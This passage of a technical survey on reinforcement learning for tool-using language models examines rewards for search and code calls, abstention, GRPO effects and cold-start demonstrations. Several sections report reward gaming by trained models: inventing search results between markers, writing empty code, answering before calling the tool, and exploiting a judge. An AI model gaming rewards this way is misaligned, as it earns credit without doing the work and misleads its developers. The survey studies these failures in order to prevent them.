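When the researchers removed the documents that supported the correct answers, six models averaged 6.2% accuracy with search, compared with 26.1% without tools. The researchers take this as evidence that the models use search to confirm what they remember. The models may also have followed misleading passages or dropped answers they couldn't confirm, which is sometimes reasonable.

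Models can rely little on memory to answer questions about facts newer than their training data. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new set. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

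To detect tool avoidance with such questions, a developer would record both whether the model searches and whether it answers correctly. If it answers wrongly without searching, it is guessing. If it searches many times and still fails, the problem is in how it searches or in the search engine. The engine must also cover recent events, but many of the search studies use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which does not.

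Later models may learn the answers to questions about new facts in training, and some of these questions are easier to guess than they look. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) took its questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, and notes that older training data may have hinted at some of the facts in them. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which is also built on new facts, models scored up to nearly 11% without tools.

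*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that models have different training cut-offs, so a fact that is new to one model may be known to another. It uses little-known subjects and multi-hop questions instead of recent facts, which makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A recent date in a question may itself prompt the model to search, so a useful test also needs undated questions about little-known subjects. It needs familiar questions too, to show whether the model skips searches only for those.

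### When the model should decline to answer

Accuracy also counts a made-up answer and an honest "not enough information" as equally wrong. An outcome-only reward gives both 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that such a reward therefore doesn't penalize fabricated answers when retrieval fails.

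Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search model that could decline to answer. If declining earns a reward r, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is greater than r. With r fixed at 0.05, the model should decline only when that chance is below 5%, but without a cold start it declined 99.9% of the time. They attribute such collapses to declining being much easier than searching in several steps.

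Their own method sets r separately for each question, higher where the model had succeeded less often before, and adjusts it if the model declines too often or too rarely. Results after a cold start, averaged over three sets of multi-hop questions, were:

| Reward for declining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
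| Set for each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

With the reward set for each question, wrong answers fell by 15.7 points and correct answers by 2.3. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the 2.3-point loss but not the larger drop in wrong answers.

The evidence that answer rewards make fabrication worse is weaker. A model trained only on worked examples without refusals never declined, even without reinforcement learning. The answer reward therefore couldn't have made this model decline less often, though it also didn't teach the model to decline. The reinforcement learning also rewarded good citations, so these runs don't isolate the effect of rewarding answers.

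The study's three outcomes are useful for checking rollouts in which the model made no tool call, though the study doesn't track whether the model searched less. If the prompt allows the model to decline and it still gives many wrong answers without searching, it is probably guessing.

### Which results point to which explanation

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Calls fall mainly on questions the model answers reliably without the tool, and requiring a call doesn't improve its answers | It no longer needs the tool there |
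| Calls fall on questions the model gets wrong without the tool, and requiring a call improves its answers | It is guessing where it should look |
| Scores with the tool on and off are equal, but the model hardly ever calls it | Unclear until a test requires calls |
| Accuracy holds on familiar questions, but the model gives wrong answers to fresh or obscure ones without searching | It is guessing where it should look |
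| The model searches on fresh questions but still gets them wrong | Poor searching or a poor search engine, not avoidance |

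## Rewards for making tool calls

If an outcome-only reward leads a model to stop calling its tools, the most direct remedy is to reward the calls themselves. A minimum-call incentive rewards or requires at least a given number of tool calls, usually one. It can bring tool use back, but a model can often earn the reward without getting anything useful from the tool.

### How large a bonus has to be

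The selection equation gives the minimum size. Take the earlier example, in which rollouts are correct 45% of the time with the tool (C = 0.45) and 60% without it (D = 0.60). If every tool-using rollout earns a bonus b, whether or not its answer is right, the initiation rate rises when

C + b > D, or b > D − C = 0.15

If only correct tool-using rollouts earn the bonus, the condition is

C(1 + b) > D, or b > D/C − 1 = 0.33

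A bonus tied to correct answers has to be larger than an unconditional one because the model receives it in only 45% of its tool-using rollouts. The difference is much greater for a model that is still bad at using the tool. If C is 0.10 and D is 0.60, an unconditional bonus must exceed 0.50 and a tied one must exceed 5. If the model never answers correctly with the tool, no tied bonus is large enough.

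As long as the accuracy gap stays at −0.15, a smaller bonus only slows the decline in tool calls. The tool-call rate takes 20 units of time to fall from 50% to 5% without a bonus, 28 with a tied bonus of 0.1, and 59 with an unconditional bonus of 0.1.

If both accuracies can rise towards 1, any bonus eventually increases tool use, because a correct answer with a tool call then receives more reward than a correct answer without one. In the idealised equation with a tied bonus of 0.1, the tool-call rate dips to 48%, returns to 50% at about time 3 and reaches 85% by time 20. It then approaches 100%, although by then the tool adds nothing to accuracy. A fixed bonus therefore tends to drive tool use to one extreme or the other.

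### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

The equation omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which matters a lot here. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and four of them earn an extra 0.1 for calling a tool. The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the rollouts that called a tool and −1 for the others. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

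The next table adds up the advantages of the four tool-using rollouts in different groups, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Group of eight, four with a tool call | No bonus | Bonus only if correct | Bonus for any call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight correct | 0 | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| All eight wrong | 0 | 0 | +4.00 |
| Only the four with a call correct | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Two correct with a call, three without | −1.03 | −0.79 | −0.63 |

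The bonus changes the update most when all eight rollouts are correct, even though the model didn't need the tool for those questions. With a tied bonus, one such group outweighs five groups in which calling the tool made the answers worse. Training on many easy questions can therefore lead a model to call its tool on every question, even with a bonus well below 0.33.

The third row shows that a tied bonus doesn't change the GRPO update when only tool-using rollouts get a question right. The bonus multiplies every nonzero reward in the group by the same factor, and the division cancels it. A tied bonus therefore only changes the update on questions that the model sometimes gets right without the tool. Any benefit on questions that require the tool has to come from a tool-calling habit learned on those other questions.

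Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Search-G1*. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the differences within a group but removes their overall scale. In practice, programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only for very small bonuses. Without the division, the advantages in the all-correct group would be +0.05 and −0.05, a tenth of those in a group with four right and four wrong answers.

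### Paying for the first search

The least demanding design pays for a search and ignores the answer. In the first stage of their training, Song and colleagues used

R = 0.5 (if the model searches at least once) + 0.5 (if the format is correct)

The first-stage reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so poor early results can't train the model to stop searching. The second-stage reward is the answer's F1 score, minus 2 if the format is wrong, so it reinforces searching only if searching improves the answers. It evidently did for the Llama model that had skipped retrieval.

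The reward can reinforce searching only if the model sometimes searches by chance. Song and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of the 350 first-stage questions, or 5,600 in total. A model that searches in 1% of these rollouts would produce about 56 examples to reinforce, but the reward would have no effect on a model that never searches.

The model receives the same reward for one search as for eight, the maximum allowed. This encourages it to make a first search but not to look up a second or third fact.

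A model might also earn the reward by inventing documents. Search results appear between a particular pair of markers, and the model can write those markers and a passage between them itself. Song and colleagues' format rule forbids documents that didn't come from a search. In the second stage, a rollout that breaks this rule ends up with a reward of at most −1, even if its answer is perfect. Developers can prevent much of this by counting the searches the program actually ran instead of the markers in the text.

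Some developers require searches. The Rufus-Air recipe, for example, requires at least two successful calls. Such a rule sets D to zero in the selection equation, so tool use grows as soon as some rollouts with enough calls succeed. But the model must then search even for facts it knows, and must search twice even when one search is enough.

### Bonuses for correct answers that used a tool

A developer can make the payment depend on the answer, so that the model can't earn it with a pointless call and a wrong answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, trained search models with

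R = F1 + 0.1 (if the model searched and F1 is above zero)

The condition is loose, since one shared word satisfies it. If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi" and the model searches and answers "Jackson, Mississippi", it gets 0.5 for the overlap plus the 0.1 bonus.

Zhong and colleagues also have the model write down the useful evidence after each search. If the final answer scores zero but these notes contain the correct answer, the rollout gets a reward of 0.2. This gives partial credit for finding the right passage even if the model then misreads it. Without this reward, their 3-billion-parameter model made 1.50 searches per question instead of 1.71, and its average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 37.3% to 36.5%. Their ablations don't isolate the effect of the 0.1 bonus.

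However, the model writes the notes itself, and the formula as written doesn't check that the answer in them came from a search result. A model could in principle list several guesses as evidence.

DeepEyes, a model that learned to zoom in on images, had a similar reward without partial credit. *Diversity Over Frequency* gives it as

R = [correct] + λ · [correct] · [used a tool]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version with λ equal to 1. A correct answer with a tool call then earns twice as much as one without. In the selection equation, tool use grows whenever 2C is greater than D, so the tool can lower accuracy by almost half and still spread.

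### Bonuses that depend on the question

A fixed bonus continues to pay for calls after the model has learned to make them. In Pixel Reasoner, Su and colleagues used a bonus that shrinks as tool use becomes more common:

R = [correct] + α · max(H − s, 0) · [used a tool] + β · min(N − n, 0)

Here s is the share of rollouts on this question that use a tool, and H is the share at which the bonus stops. The last term penalises a rollout if its number of calls, n, exceeds N.

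If α and H are both 0.5 (invented values), a tool call earns an extra 0.20 when 10% of rollouts use a tool, 0.10 when 30% do, and nothing when 50% or more do. If the accuracy gap stays at −0.15, tool use settles at 20%, where the bonus exactly offsets the gap. If the share rose above 20%, the bonus would shrink and tool use would fall back, and the reverse would happen if it dropped below. A fixed bonus doesn't create this equilibrium because it stays the same however many rollouts use a tool.

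GRPO weakens this balance. In a group where every answer is correct, even a tiny remaining bonus has full strength until s reaches H, and nothing reduces tool use after that. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, this reward raised tool use to nearly 100% despite the cut-off.

*Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a bonus aimed at questions that require a search. If every rollout without a search fails and at least one with a search succeeds, each successful rollout that searched earns an extra 1.0. This seems well designed, since the bonus is never given for searching on a question the model has just answered from memory.

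Under GRPO, though, the bonus nearly cancels out. Suppose four of eight rollouts search and two of those are correct, while the other four answer directly and fail. With the answer reward alone, the two correct rollouts have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. The bonus raises the reward of the correct rollouts from 1 to 2, which doubles both the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean, so the advantages stay the same.

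The bonus can still matter if the reward has other parts. Shi and colleagues also reward correct formatting, and doubling the reward for a correct answer makes differences in format count for less. The bonus would matter more in an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The condition for the bonus remains useful as a diagnostic because it identifies questions where searching affected whether the answer was correct.

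### A known solution in every group

Ye and colleagues instead wanted a model to make fewer calls without stopping entirely, so they penalized calls and added a safeguard they call a floor. The floor is a successful rollout from the training data that they add to every group for the same question. Despite its name, it doesn't set a minimum number of calls.

Their reward multiplies the value of the answer by an efficiency factor:

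R = V · (1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u)))

V is 1 for a correct answer, and a wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence the model found. The penalty u is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of calls, with repeats counted twice, divided by an estimate of the number the question needs. The second is the share of the necessary evidence that the model missed. The factor γ sets how steeply the reward changes with u.

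With γ at 1, a correct answer that finds all the evidence in half the estimated number of calls has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 1.23. A correct guess without any calls misses all the evidence, so its cost is 1 and its reward is 1.00, the same reward as a correct answer that uses the full estimated number of calls. Skipping the search is therefore no longer the lowest-cost way to answer correctly.

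The added rollout matters most when the model's own attempts all fail. Suppose eight rollouts answer directly and get the question wrong. They all score zero, so without the added rollout GRPO gives the model no learning signal. When the known solution is added and succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.83 and each failure has −0.35, so the update moves the model away from answering directly and towards the known solution. If the known solution scores below the group's average, its advantage is set to zero, so the model isn't penalised for doing better than it.

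Tool calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes Ye and colleagues trained, including 27 billion parameters, the size at which OTC-PO collapsed. Their main experiments don't test the added rollout separately from the penalty for missing evidence, so it is unclear how much each contributed. When they removed the penalty from a 9-billion-parameter model, its calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question and its success rate barely changed. But OTC-PO had not collapsed at that size, so the result is little evidence of which part prevents collapse.

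### Paying only for useful calls

A further option is to judge each call. In Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, the model writes Python code to crop or adjust an image. The same model, under a separate prompt, then looks at the question and the new image and decides whether the image shows what the question asks about. The tool reward is

r = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

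and the total reward adds 0.2 times this ratio to 1 for a correct answer. It also subtracts 0.2 for bad formatting and another 0.2 if the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.

If a rollout makes four calls, of which one crashes and one shows the wrong part of the image, the ratio of useful calls to total calls is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.1. A single useful call earns the full 0.2. Extra calls can't raise the bonus above that, so the model has no incentive to make unnecessary calls, but it also gets no direct encouragement to make several when a question needs them. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the tool reward from 0.1 to 0.8, and the model made about one call per question at every weight. Accuracy was highest at 0.2 and fell at higher weights, especially on reasoning questions.

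They also compared this reward with a version that gave the tool bonus only for correct answers. In that version, the share of calls that failed to run jumped to about 18% on two occasions, and the number of calls fell towards zero and never recovered. When the bonus did not depend on correctness, few calls failed and the model settled at about one call per rollout.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to hard questions. If the model can't find the answer, it gets none of a bonus tied to a correct answer, however well it uses the tool, so nothing discourages it from writing broken code.

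The threshold calculation gives a similar explanation. With illustrative accuracies of 0.45 for C and 0.60 for D, a bonus of 0.2 that requires a correct answer raises the average reward of tool-using rollouts to at most 0.54, still below 0.60. A bonus of the same size that doesn't depend on correctness can raise it to 0.65, but it exceeds 0.60 only if the ratio of useful calls averages more than 0.75.

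In *Diversity Over Frequency*, by contrast, a tied bonus took tool use to 100%. The choice of questions may be part of the reason. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues removed every question their model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. This would leave fewer groups in which every answer is correct, where GRPO magnifies a tied bonus most. The tools also differed, and free-form code can fail in many more ways than a simple zoom. Neither comparison varied these factors separately.

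### Did the answer depend on the search?

An image can show the right object and still play no part in the answer. Cheng and colleagues tackle this problem for search. They estimate two quantities:

- b is the probability that the model could answer the question without searching.
- d is the probability that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved passages.

Correct answers then earn

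with a search: 1 + λ · d · (1 − b) − η (if the model searched more than once)

without a search: 1 + α · b

Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones. With invented weights of 0.5 for λ and α, the rewards for two questions would be:

| Question | b | d | Correct after one search | Correct without searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of a famous singer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| Birthplace of an obscure singer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

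The same model therefore gets a higher reward for answering directly in one case and for searching in the other. Most of the bonuses above can't distinguish between the two cases.

Measuring b and d directly would mean running the model again for every question and every search rollout. Cheng and colleagues do this for only 300 questions and train two simple classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal state. They repeat the process every 25 updates because the classifiers go out of date quickly. When they stopped refreshing the classifiers, the predictions of b were no better than chance after 150 updates (AUC 0.48 and 0.50 for models with 3 and 7 billion weights, where 0.5 is chance). With refreshing, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.80.

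On Natural Questions, a set of real queries from Google users, the larger model reached an exact-match accuracy of 0.512 with 1.86 searches per question. Their version of Search-R1, which included a bonus for direct answers, reached 0.417 with 3.09 searches. They also removed parts of the reward and tested the larger model on 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Reward | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
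| Full reward | 0.475 | 2.50 |
| No payment for relying on passages | 0.463 | 1.80 |
| No adjustment of that payment for need | 0.444 | 2.76 |
| No bonus for direct answers | 0.451 | 2.61 |
| No charge for repeated searches | 0.449 | 3.14 |

Rewarding reliance on the passages made the model search more and slightly improved its accuracy. Without the adjustment for need, the model searched even more and did worse. The evidence favours rewarding searches selectively over rewarding all of them.

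GRPO can magnify small reward differences here too. If every rollout in a group is correct and has searched once, differences in d alone determine the advantages. The classifier might score the rollouts 0.80 and 0.82, and the update would give that difference as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### Teaching the tool before rewarding the answer

Dong and colleagues reward tool use and correct answers in separate stages of training. Their model can zoom, rotate and flip images and draw points and lines on them. In the first stage, they reward only how well it uses these tools, on questions where they know the right action. In the second, they reward correct answers and formatting, and the model may call tools freely.

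For zooming, the first stage compares the model's crop with a known box around the target:

score = 2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

TP is the part of the target inside the crop, FN is the part left out, and FP is the rest of the crop. If the target covers 100 pixels and the crop includes all of them and 900 others, the score is 200 / (200 + 90), or 0.69. An ordinary F1 score would be 0.18. The lower weight on extra area makes sense because a loose crop is still useful, whereas one that misses the target isn't. When Dong and colleagues reduced this weight from 1 to 0.1, accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of fine detail in images, rose from 42.9% to 46.3%, and calls rose from 2.1 to 3.2 per question.

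For rotation, the model earns a reward of 1 if it turns the image the right way up. For drawing, it earns partial credit, which decreases the farther its mark is from the correct position. An all-or-nothing drawing reward gave the model too little to learn from, and the model marked points 0.23 times per question, compared with 0.64 with partial credit.

They compared this two-stage curriculum with three ways of training in one stage:

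| Reward | Calls per question during training | Rotated documents | VisualProbe | Average of 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | About 1 | 62.6 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Answer, plus 1 if correct with a tool | Slightly more | 71.1 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
| Answer and tool skill together | No figure | 58.1 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| Tool skill first, then answer | 3 to 5 | 77.3 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

(The call counts for the curriculum come from its second stage. The averages combine accuracy with a text-similarity score for three sets of document questions.)

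The second stage of the curriculum gives no reward for using tools, yet the model kept making three to five calls per question. The selection equation predicts this if the first stage made rollouts that used tools more accurate than those that answered directly, but Dong and colleagues don't report the two accuracies separately.

Training both skills at once gave the lowest average. Dong and colleagues found that the model often fell back on reasoning in text, and they suspect the two goals conflict.

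The two-stage model also had an extra 200 training steps, but more training alone doesn't explain its lead. Two other versions went through both stages with only half of the tool reward, and they averaged 64.0 and 64.1, no better than the answer-only model. Questions about rotated documents and shrunken infographics accounted for two thirds of the two-stage model's gain over the answer-only model. The average gain on the other nine scores was 1.4 points.

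### How models earn the reward without using the tool

The average of about one call in Dong and colleagues' answer-plus-bonus run is easy to misread, because a bonus for using any tool rewards only the first call. A model can get the full bonus by making exactly one. Dong and colleagues also noticed that this model often wrote its answer before calling the tool. In those cases, the call could not have affected the answer, even if the crop was perfect.

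The most extreme case is the code-writing pilot of Hong and colleagues, in which the model wrote one block of mostly empty code per question. Checking that the code runs wouldn't catch this, because code containing only comments runs without errors. The reward has to depend on what the call produced or what happened to it afterwards.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect tool calls that don't help the model answer. Wang and colleagues removed one or both of their safeguards, which scale the bonus by usefulness and tell the model whether an image is helpful. A much larger model then checked the rollouts that produced images and ended in a correct answer. The last column gives the share of these rollouts that had at least one useful image, measured on a set of very high-resolution pictures.

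| Training | Average accuracy on three sets of detail questions | Correct rollouts with a useful image |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 79.4% | 53.1% |
| Bonus not scaled by usefulness | 78.1% | 9.8% |
| No verdict shown to the model | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 4.6% |

Without the scaling, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, but useful images almost disappeared from the correct rollouts. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the number of calls would have noticed little wrong.

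Rewards for using tools well can also have unwanted effects. In the first stage of their curriculum, Dong and colleagues base half of the tool reward on the best call in the rollout and half on the call the model names in its answer. When they rewarded only the best call, the model made many redundant calls, since bad attempts did not lower the reward. When they rewarded only the named call, the model became cautious and explored little.

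The model also learned a shortcut in the rotation task. When the training set included documents that were already upright, it often named the original image as the correct one without checking. Training only on rotated and flipped documents removed the shortcut. Accuracy on rotated documents rose from 67.1% to 79.4%, and tool calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3 per question.

The model can learn to optimize for a judge's scores in the same way. Wang and colleagues suspect that a large tool reward makes the model answer less accurately in order to make calls that the judge scores highly. A model that acts as its own judge may also become more lenient during training, although using a far larger model as the judge instead left accuracy almost unchanged. Occasionally comparing the judge's scores with those from a separate judge or from people would show whether they have diverged.

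### When each reward is likely to help

A model that hardly ever writes a valid call probably needs only a short training stage that rewards searching. If the tool improves its answers, the answer reward alone can then sustain the calls. If calls return to zero once the search reward ends, making that reward permanent would hide the problem, and it would be better to find out why the tool doesn't help.

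When calls often crash or the model has little skill with the tool, rewarding useful calls whether or not the final answer is right is safer than giving a bonus only when it is right, because the model also gets feedback on questions it gets wrong. A curriculum is more attractive when the developer can easily generate correct actions, as with rotated images, where the correct action is to reverse the rotation. It would be harder to set up for open-ended search, where many queries can lead to the same fact.

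A tied bonus fits best when tool-using rollouts are nearly as accurate as direct ones and the developer doesn't mind some unnecessary calls. With GRPO, it is worth removing questions the model always gets right, or not dividing by the standard deviation. A bonus that fades as calls become common limits unnecessary calls, provided someone checks that tool use levels off.

The case for a reward that estimates the need for a tool call, like that of Cheng and colleagues, is strongest when the training data mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. This reward takes more work to run, and the developer must constantly update its estimates. Adding a known solution to each group of attempts makes most sense when the developer penalizes tool calls or when every attempt in a group fails, but it requires a successful example for every question.

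Some tools don't improve the model's answers to the training questions. A bonus for calling these tools can keep the model calling them, but the model gets no reward for reading the results carefully, so it is unlikely to learn how.

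## Demonstrations of tool use before and during training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen tool calls that the model already makes. If the model makes hardly any, a developer can demonstrate tool use, usually by training the model on example solutions before reinforcement learning, which is called a cold start. Each update makes the next token of the example more likely. Developers again mask the text that tools return, so that the model isn't trained to predict it.

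### What a cold start changes

Demonstrations most directly affect how often the model tries a tool. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a Python tool to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason at length in text. The model hardly called the tool at the start of reinforcement learning, and its calls then fell to zero, even though the reward included an extra 0.1 for each call. Too few rollouts earned the bonus for it to matter. When the same model was first trained on 3,000 demonstrations, it kept using Python during reinforcement learning.

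A cold start also changes how often tool-using rollouts succeed, depending on the quality of the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues compared two sets of demonstrations on a related 4-billion-weight model. One was the ReTool data, in which Feng and colleagues had replaced written calculations with code. The other came from a model specialised in programming that solved each problem with a working Python tool, so its solutions also showed why it made each call and how it recovered from errors. After the cold start alone, the model solved 3.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with the first set and 29.8% with the second.

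Even the better score is below the 47.4% that Yu and colleagues list for the original model reasoning in text. A cold start can therefore teach a model to call its tool often while its direct answers are still more reliable. The selection equation predicts that tool use will then decline again, unless practice makes the model's answers with the tool as reliable as its direct ones.

Third, demonstrations can narrow or broaden the range of approaches a model tries, which researchers usually track through entropy. If all eight rollouts in a group follow the same route, they tend to succeed or fail together, and GRPO then gets no training signal from them.

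### Five starting points for one model

In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from five starting points. All five runs used GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and at most 50 Python calls in each. The researchers made their own demonstrations by having a larger model solve competition problems with Python, and kept 45,000 solutions in which the answer was correct and all the code ran.

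| Starting point | Calls in the demonstrations | Calls during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | None | Stay minimal |
| No cold start, reward only for correct answers that used the tool | None | Rise, then often fall back to brief checks |
| ReTool data | Mostly one or two | Rise, then fall to a low level |
| DemyAgent data (the 3,000 demonstrations of Yu and colleagues) | Mostly one or two | Reach about four |
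| ASTER data | Many more long solutions | Stay high |

The ASTER run was also the most accurate. The runs that began with ReTool and DemyAgent data did no better than the run without a cold start, so demonstrations don't always help.

The second run shows the limits of forcing tool use. Direct answers receive no reward, so the initiation rate should rise, but a single call is enough for the full reward. This model could already solve most of the problems in text, so it could work out the answer first and then check it with a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues call this interaction collapse because the model still calls its tool but no longer uses it over several steps.

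Yu and colleagues found that their demonstrations clearly improved the same model's results, but in the ASTER comparison those demonstrations gave no advantage over starting without any. The training differed in several ways. Yu and colleagues gave a bonus for tool calls and limited responses to 16,384 tokens, about half the length that Zhang and colleagues allowed. A tighter limit probably does more harm to a model that reasons at length in text than to one that uses Python for calculations.

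Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the models on planning, coding, error handling and efficient tool use, and the ASTER model scored highest. These scores add little information beyond the call counts, because under the scoring guide a model that does long calculations by hand gets the lowest marks for efficiency. A model without a cold start would score badly on efficiency even if it solved every problem.

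### Fewer demonstrations, more calls in each

Zhang and colleagues then grouped their 45,000 demonstrations by the number of tool calls, gave the model a cold start on each group separately, and ran the same reinforcement learning each time. The last column shows the estimated number of cold-start updates, assuming they kept their usual six passes over the data and batches of 128.

| Demonstrations | Number | Rank by final accuracy on AIME 2025 | Cold-start updates |
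|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine calls | 4,000 | 1 | About 190 |
| All | 45,000 | 2 | About 2,100 |
| At most five calls | 37,000 | 3 | About 1,700 |
| At most one call | 22,000 | 4 | About 1,000 |

The smallest set gave the best result. During reinforcement learning, the number of tool calls stayed close to the number in the demonstrations, and the model trained on demonstrations with at least nine calls also kept the highest entropy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long solutions with many calls leave the model more room to explore.

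The sets differ in more than the number of calls per demonstration. The model trained on 4,000 demonstrations received about a tenth as many updates as the one trained on all 45,000, so it may have stayed closer to the original model, and that alone could preserve variety. But the number of updates can't explain the whole ranking, because the set with at most one call involved fewer updates than the two sets ranked just above it. Problems that take nine calls may also be harder or more instructive. Training on a random sample of 4,000 demonstrations would show how much of the advantage comes from the set's smaller size.

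For their final model, Zhang and colleagues used the 4,000 demonstrations and trained in two stages, with 18,000 tokens of context and then 32,000. Before the second stage, they removed problems that the model always solved. The original model scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 in text, and the cold start lowered accuracy to 54.6%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 85.0%, or 90.0% with a longer limit at test time. The average number of calls fell during the first stage and rose again in the second. A developer who chose demonstrations by accuracy straight after the cold start might have rejected this set.

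The limit on calls during training affected what the model could do later. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions from the 4,000 demonstrations, one with at most 10 calls per rollout and one with at most 50, and then varied the limit at test time:

| Limit during training | Accuracy with 2 calls allowed | Accuracy with 256 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| 50 calls | 32.3% | 83.0% |

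The version trained with the generous limit had come to depend on many calls, and did much worse when it could make only two.

### One call, a few calls or many

Hu and colleagues found that demonstrations with many calls can have the opposite effect. They built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with one call, two to three calls, or at least four calls in each tool-using solution. Every set had 750 solutions with the zoom tool, 750 with Python and the same 500 with no tool, and the total number of tokens was about the same. They trained one model on each set for a single pass, then gave all three models 32 GRPO updates on identical questions, rewarding only correct answers.

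The arrows run from the end of the cold start to the end of reinforcement learning, on 6,431 test questions.

| | One call | Two to three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens before each call in the demonstrations | 623 | 302 | 161 |
| Tool initiation rate | 67.7% → 75.0% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 50.6% → 5.4% |
| Call depth | 1.2 → 1.3 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| Accuracy with tools on | 59.3% → 67.7% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 43.5% → 66.2% |
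| Accuracy with tools off | 59.7% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% | 63.5% → 68.9% |
| Tools on minus tools off | −0.3 → 0.0 | −14.7 → −2.9 | −20.1 → −2.7 |

(Differences use unrounded scores.)

With tools enabled, the models ended within 1.5 points of each other, although one called a tool on three quarters of the questions and another on one in twenty.

The scores after the cold start suggest why. If rollouts without a call are equally accurate with tools on or off, the difference between the tools-on and tools-off scores equals the initiation rate times the accuracy gap, C − D. Dividing by the initiation rate gives a gap of about −0.5 points for the one-call model, −25 for the middle one and −40 for the model trained on four or more calls. The selection equation correctly predicts that the last model's initiation rate would fall fastest. It doesn't explain why the one-call model's rate rose, since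 a gap near zero should keep the rate roughly steady, but the gap on the training questions may have been different.

Hu and colleagues propose that the models used tools badly because the demonstrations contained too little reasoning before each call. The difference between demonstration sets was largest for Python, with 991 tokens before each call in the set with one call per demonstration and 134 in the set with four or more. The calls that remained after reinforcement learning also followed longer reasoning. In the model trained on demonstrations with four or more calls, the text before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens.

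Comparing these three sets can't separate the effect of the number of calls from that of the reasoning before each one, because the total length was fixed and solutions with more calls had less room for reasoning around each call.

### Does longer reasoning before a call help?

To test their explanation, Hu and colleagues took the set with four or more calls and kept the solutions with the most reasoning per call. They made two filtered sets, one with about half of the original training tokens and the other with about a quarter. They repeated the smaller sets so that each model trained on roughly the same number of tokens, and added several controls. The table shows accuracy with tools on after reinforcement learning.

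| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full set, 2,000 solutions | 66.2% |
| Most reasoning per call, half of the tokens (720 solutions) | 67.9% |
| Most reasoning per call, a quarter of the tokens (320 solutions) | 69.8% |
| Random, a quarter of the tokens | 66.7% |
| Random, but with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths | 68.4% |
| Most reasoning in total, a quarter of the tokens | 65.2% |
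| The 720 solutions with the reasoning before each call cut by half | 65.9% |

Simply repeating a smaller set had little effect. About half of the smallest filtered set's advantage over the plain random set disappeared when the random set had a similar mix of solutions. The remaining 1.4 points could be due to longer reasoning, but that is a small difference between single runs. When Hu and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, the full set's accuracy had a mean of 67.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The smallest filtered set's mean was 69.6%, so filtering seems to help, though by about 2 points rather than 3.5. In a newer 4-billion-parameter model, filtering added 1.7 points.

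The shortened solutions are more direct evidence because they contain the same questions, calls and answers as the originals. Hu and colleagues kept the opening sentences and the last sentence before each call and deleted the middle. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points, even though they doubled the number of passes to make up for the lost text. But deleting the middle also leaves gaps in the argument, so the examples' incoherence, as well as their shorter length, may have lowered accuracy.

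Filtering did not prevent the collapse in tool use. During the 32 updates, the initiation rate fell from 57% to 6% with the smallest filtered set, much like the fall from 62% to 8% with the full set. The results differed only when Hu and colleagues doubled the length of training. The filtered model's rate then recovered to 19.1%, while the rate of the model trained on the full set fell to 0.12%. The smallest filtered set still averaged only 263 reasoning tokens before each call, fewer than the set with two to three calls, which had also led to a large decline.

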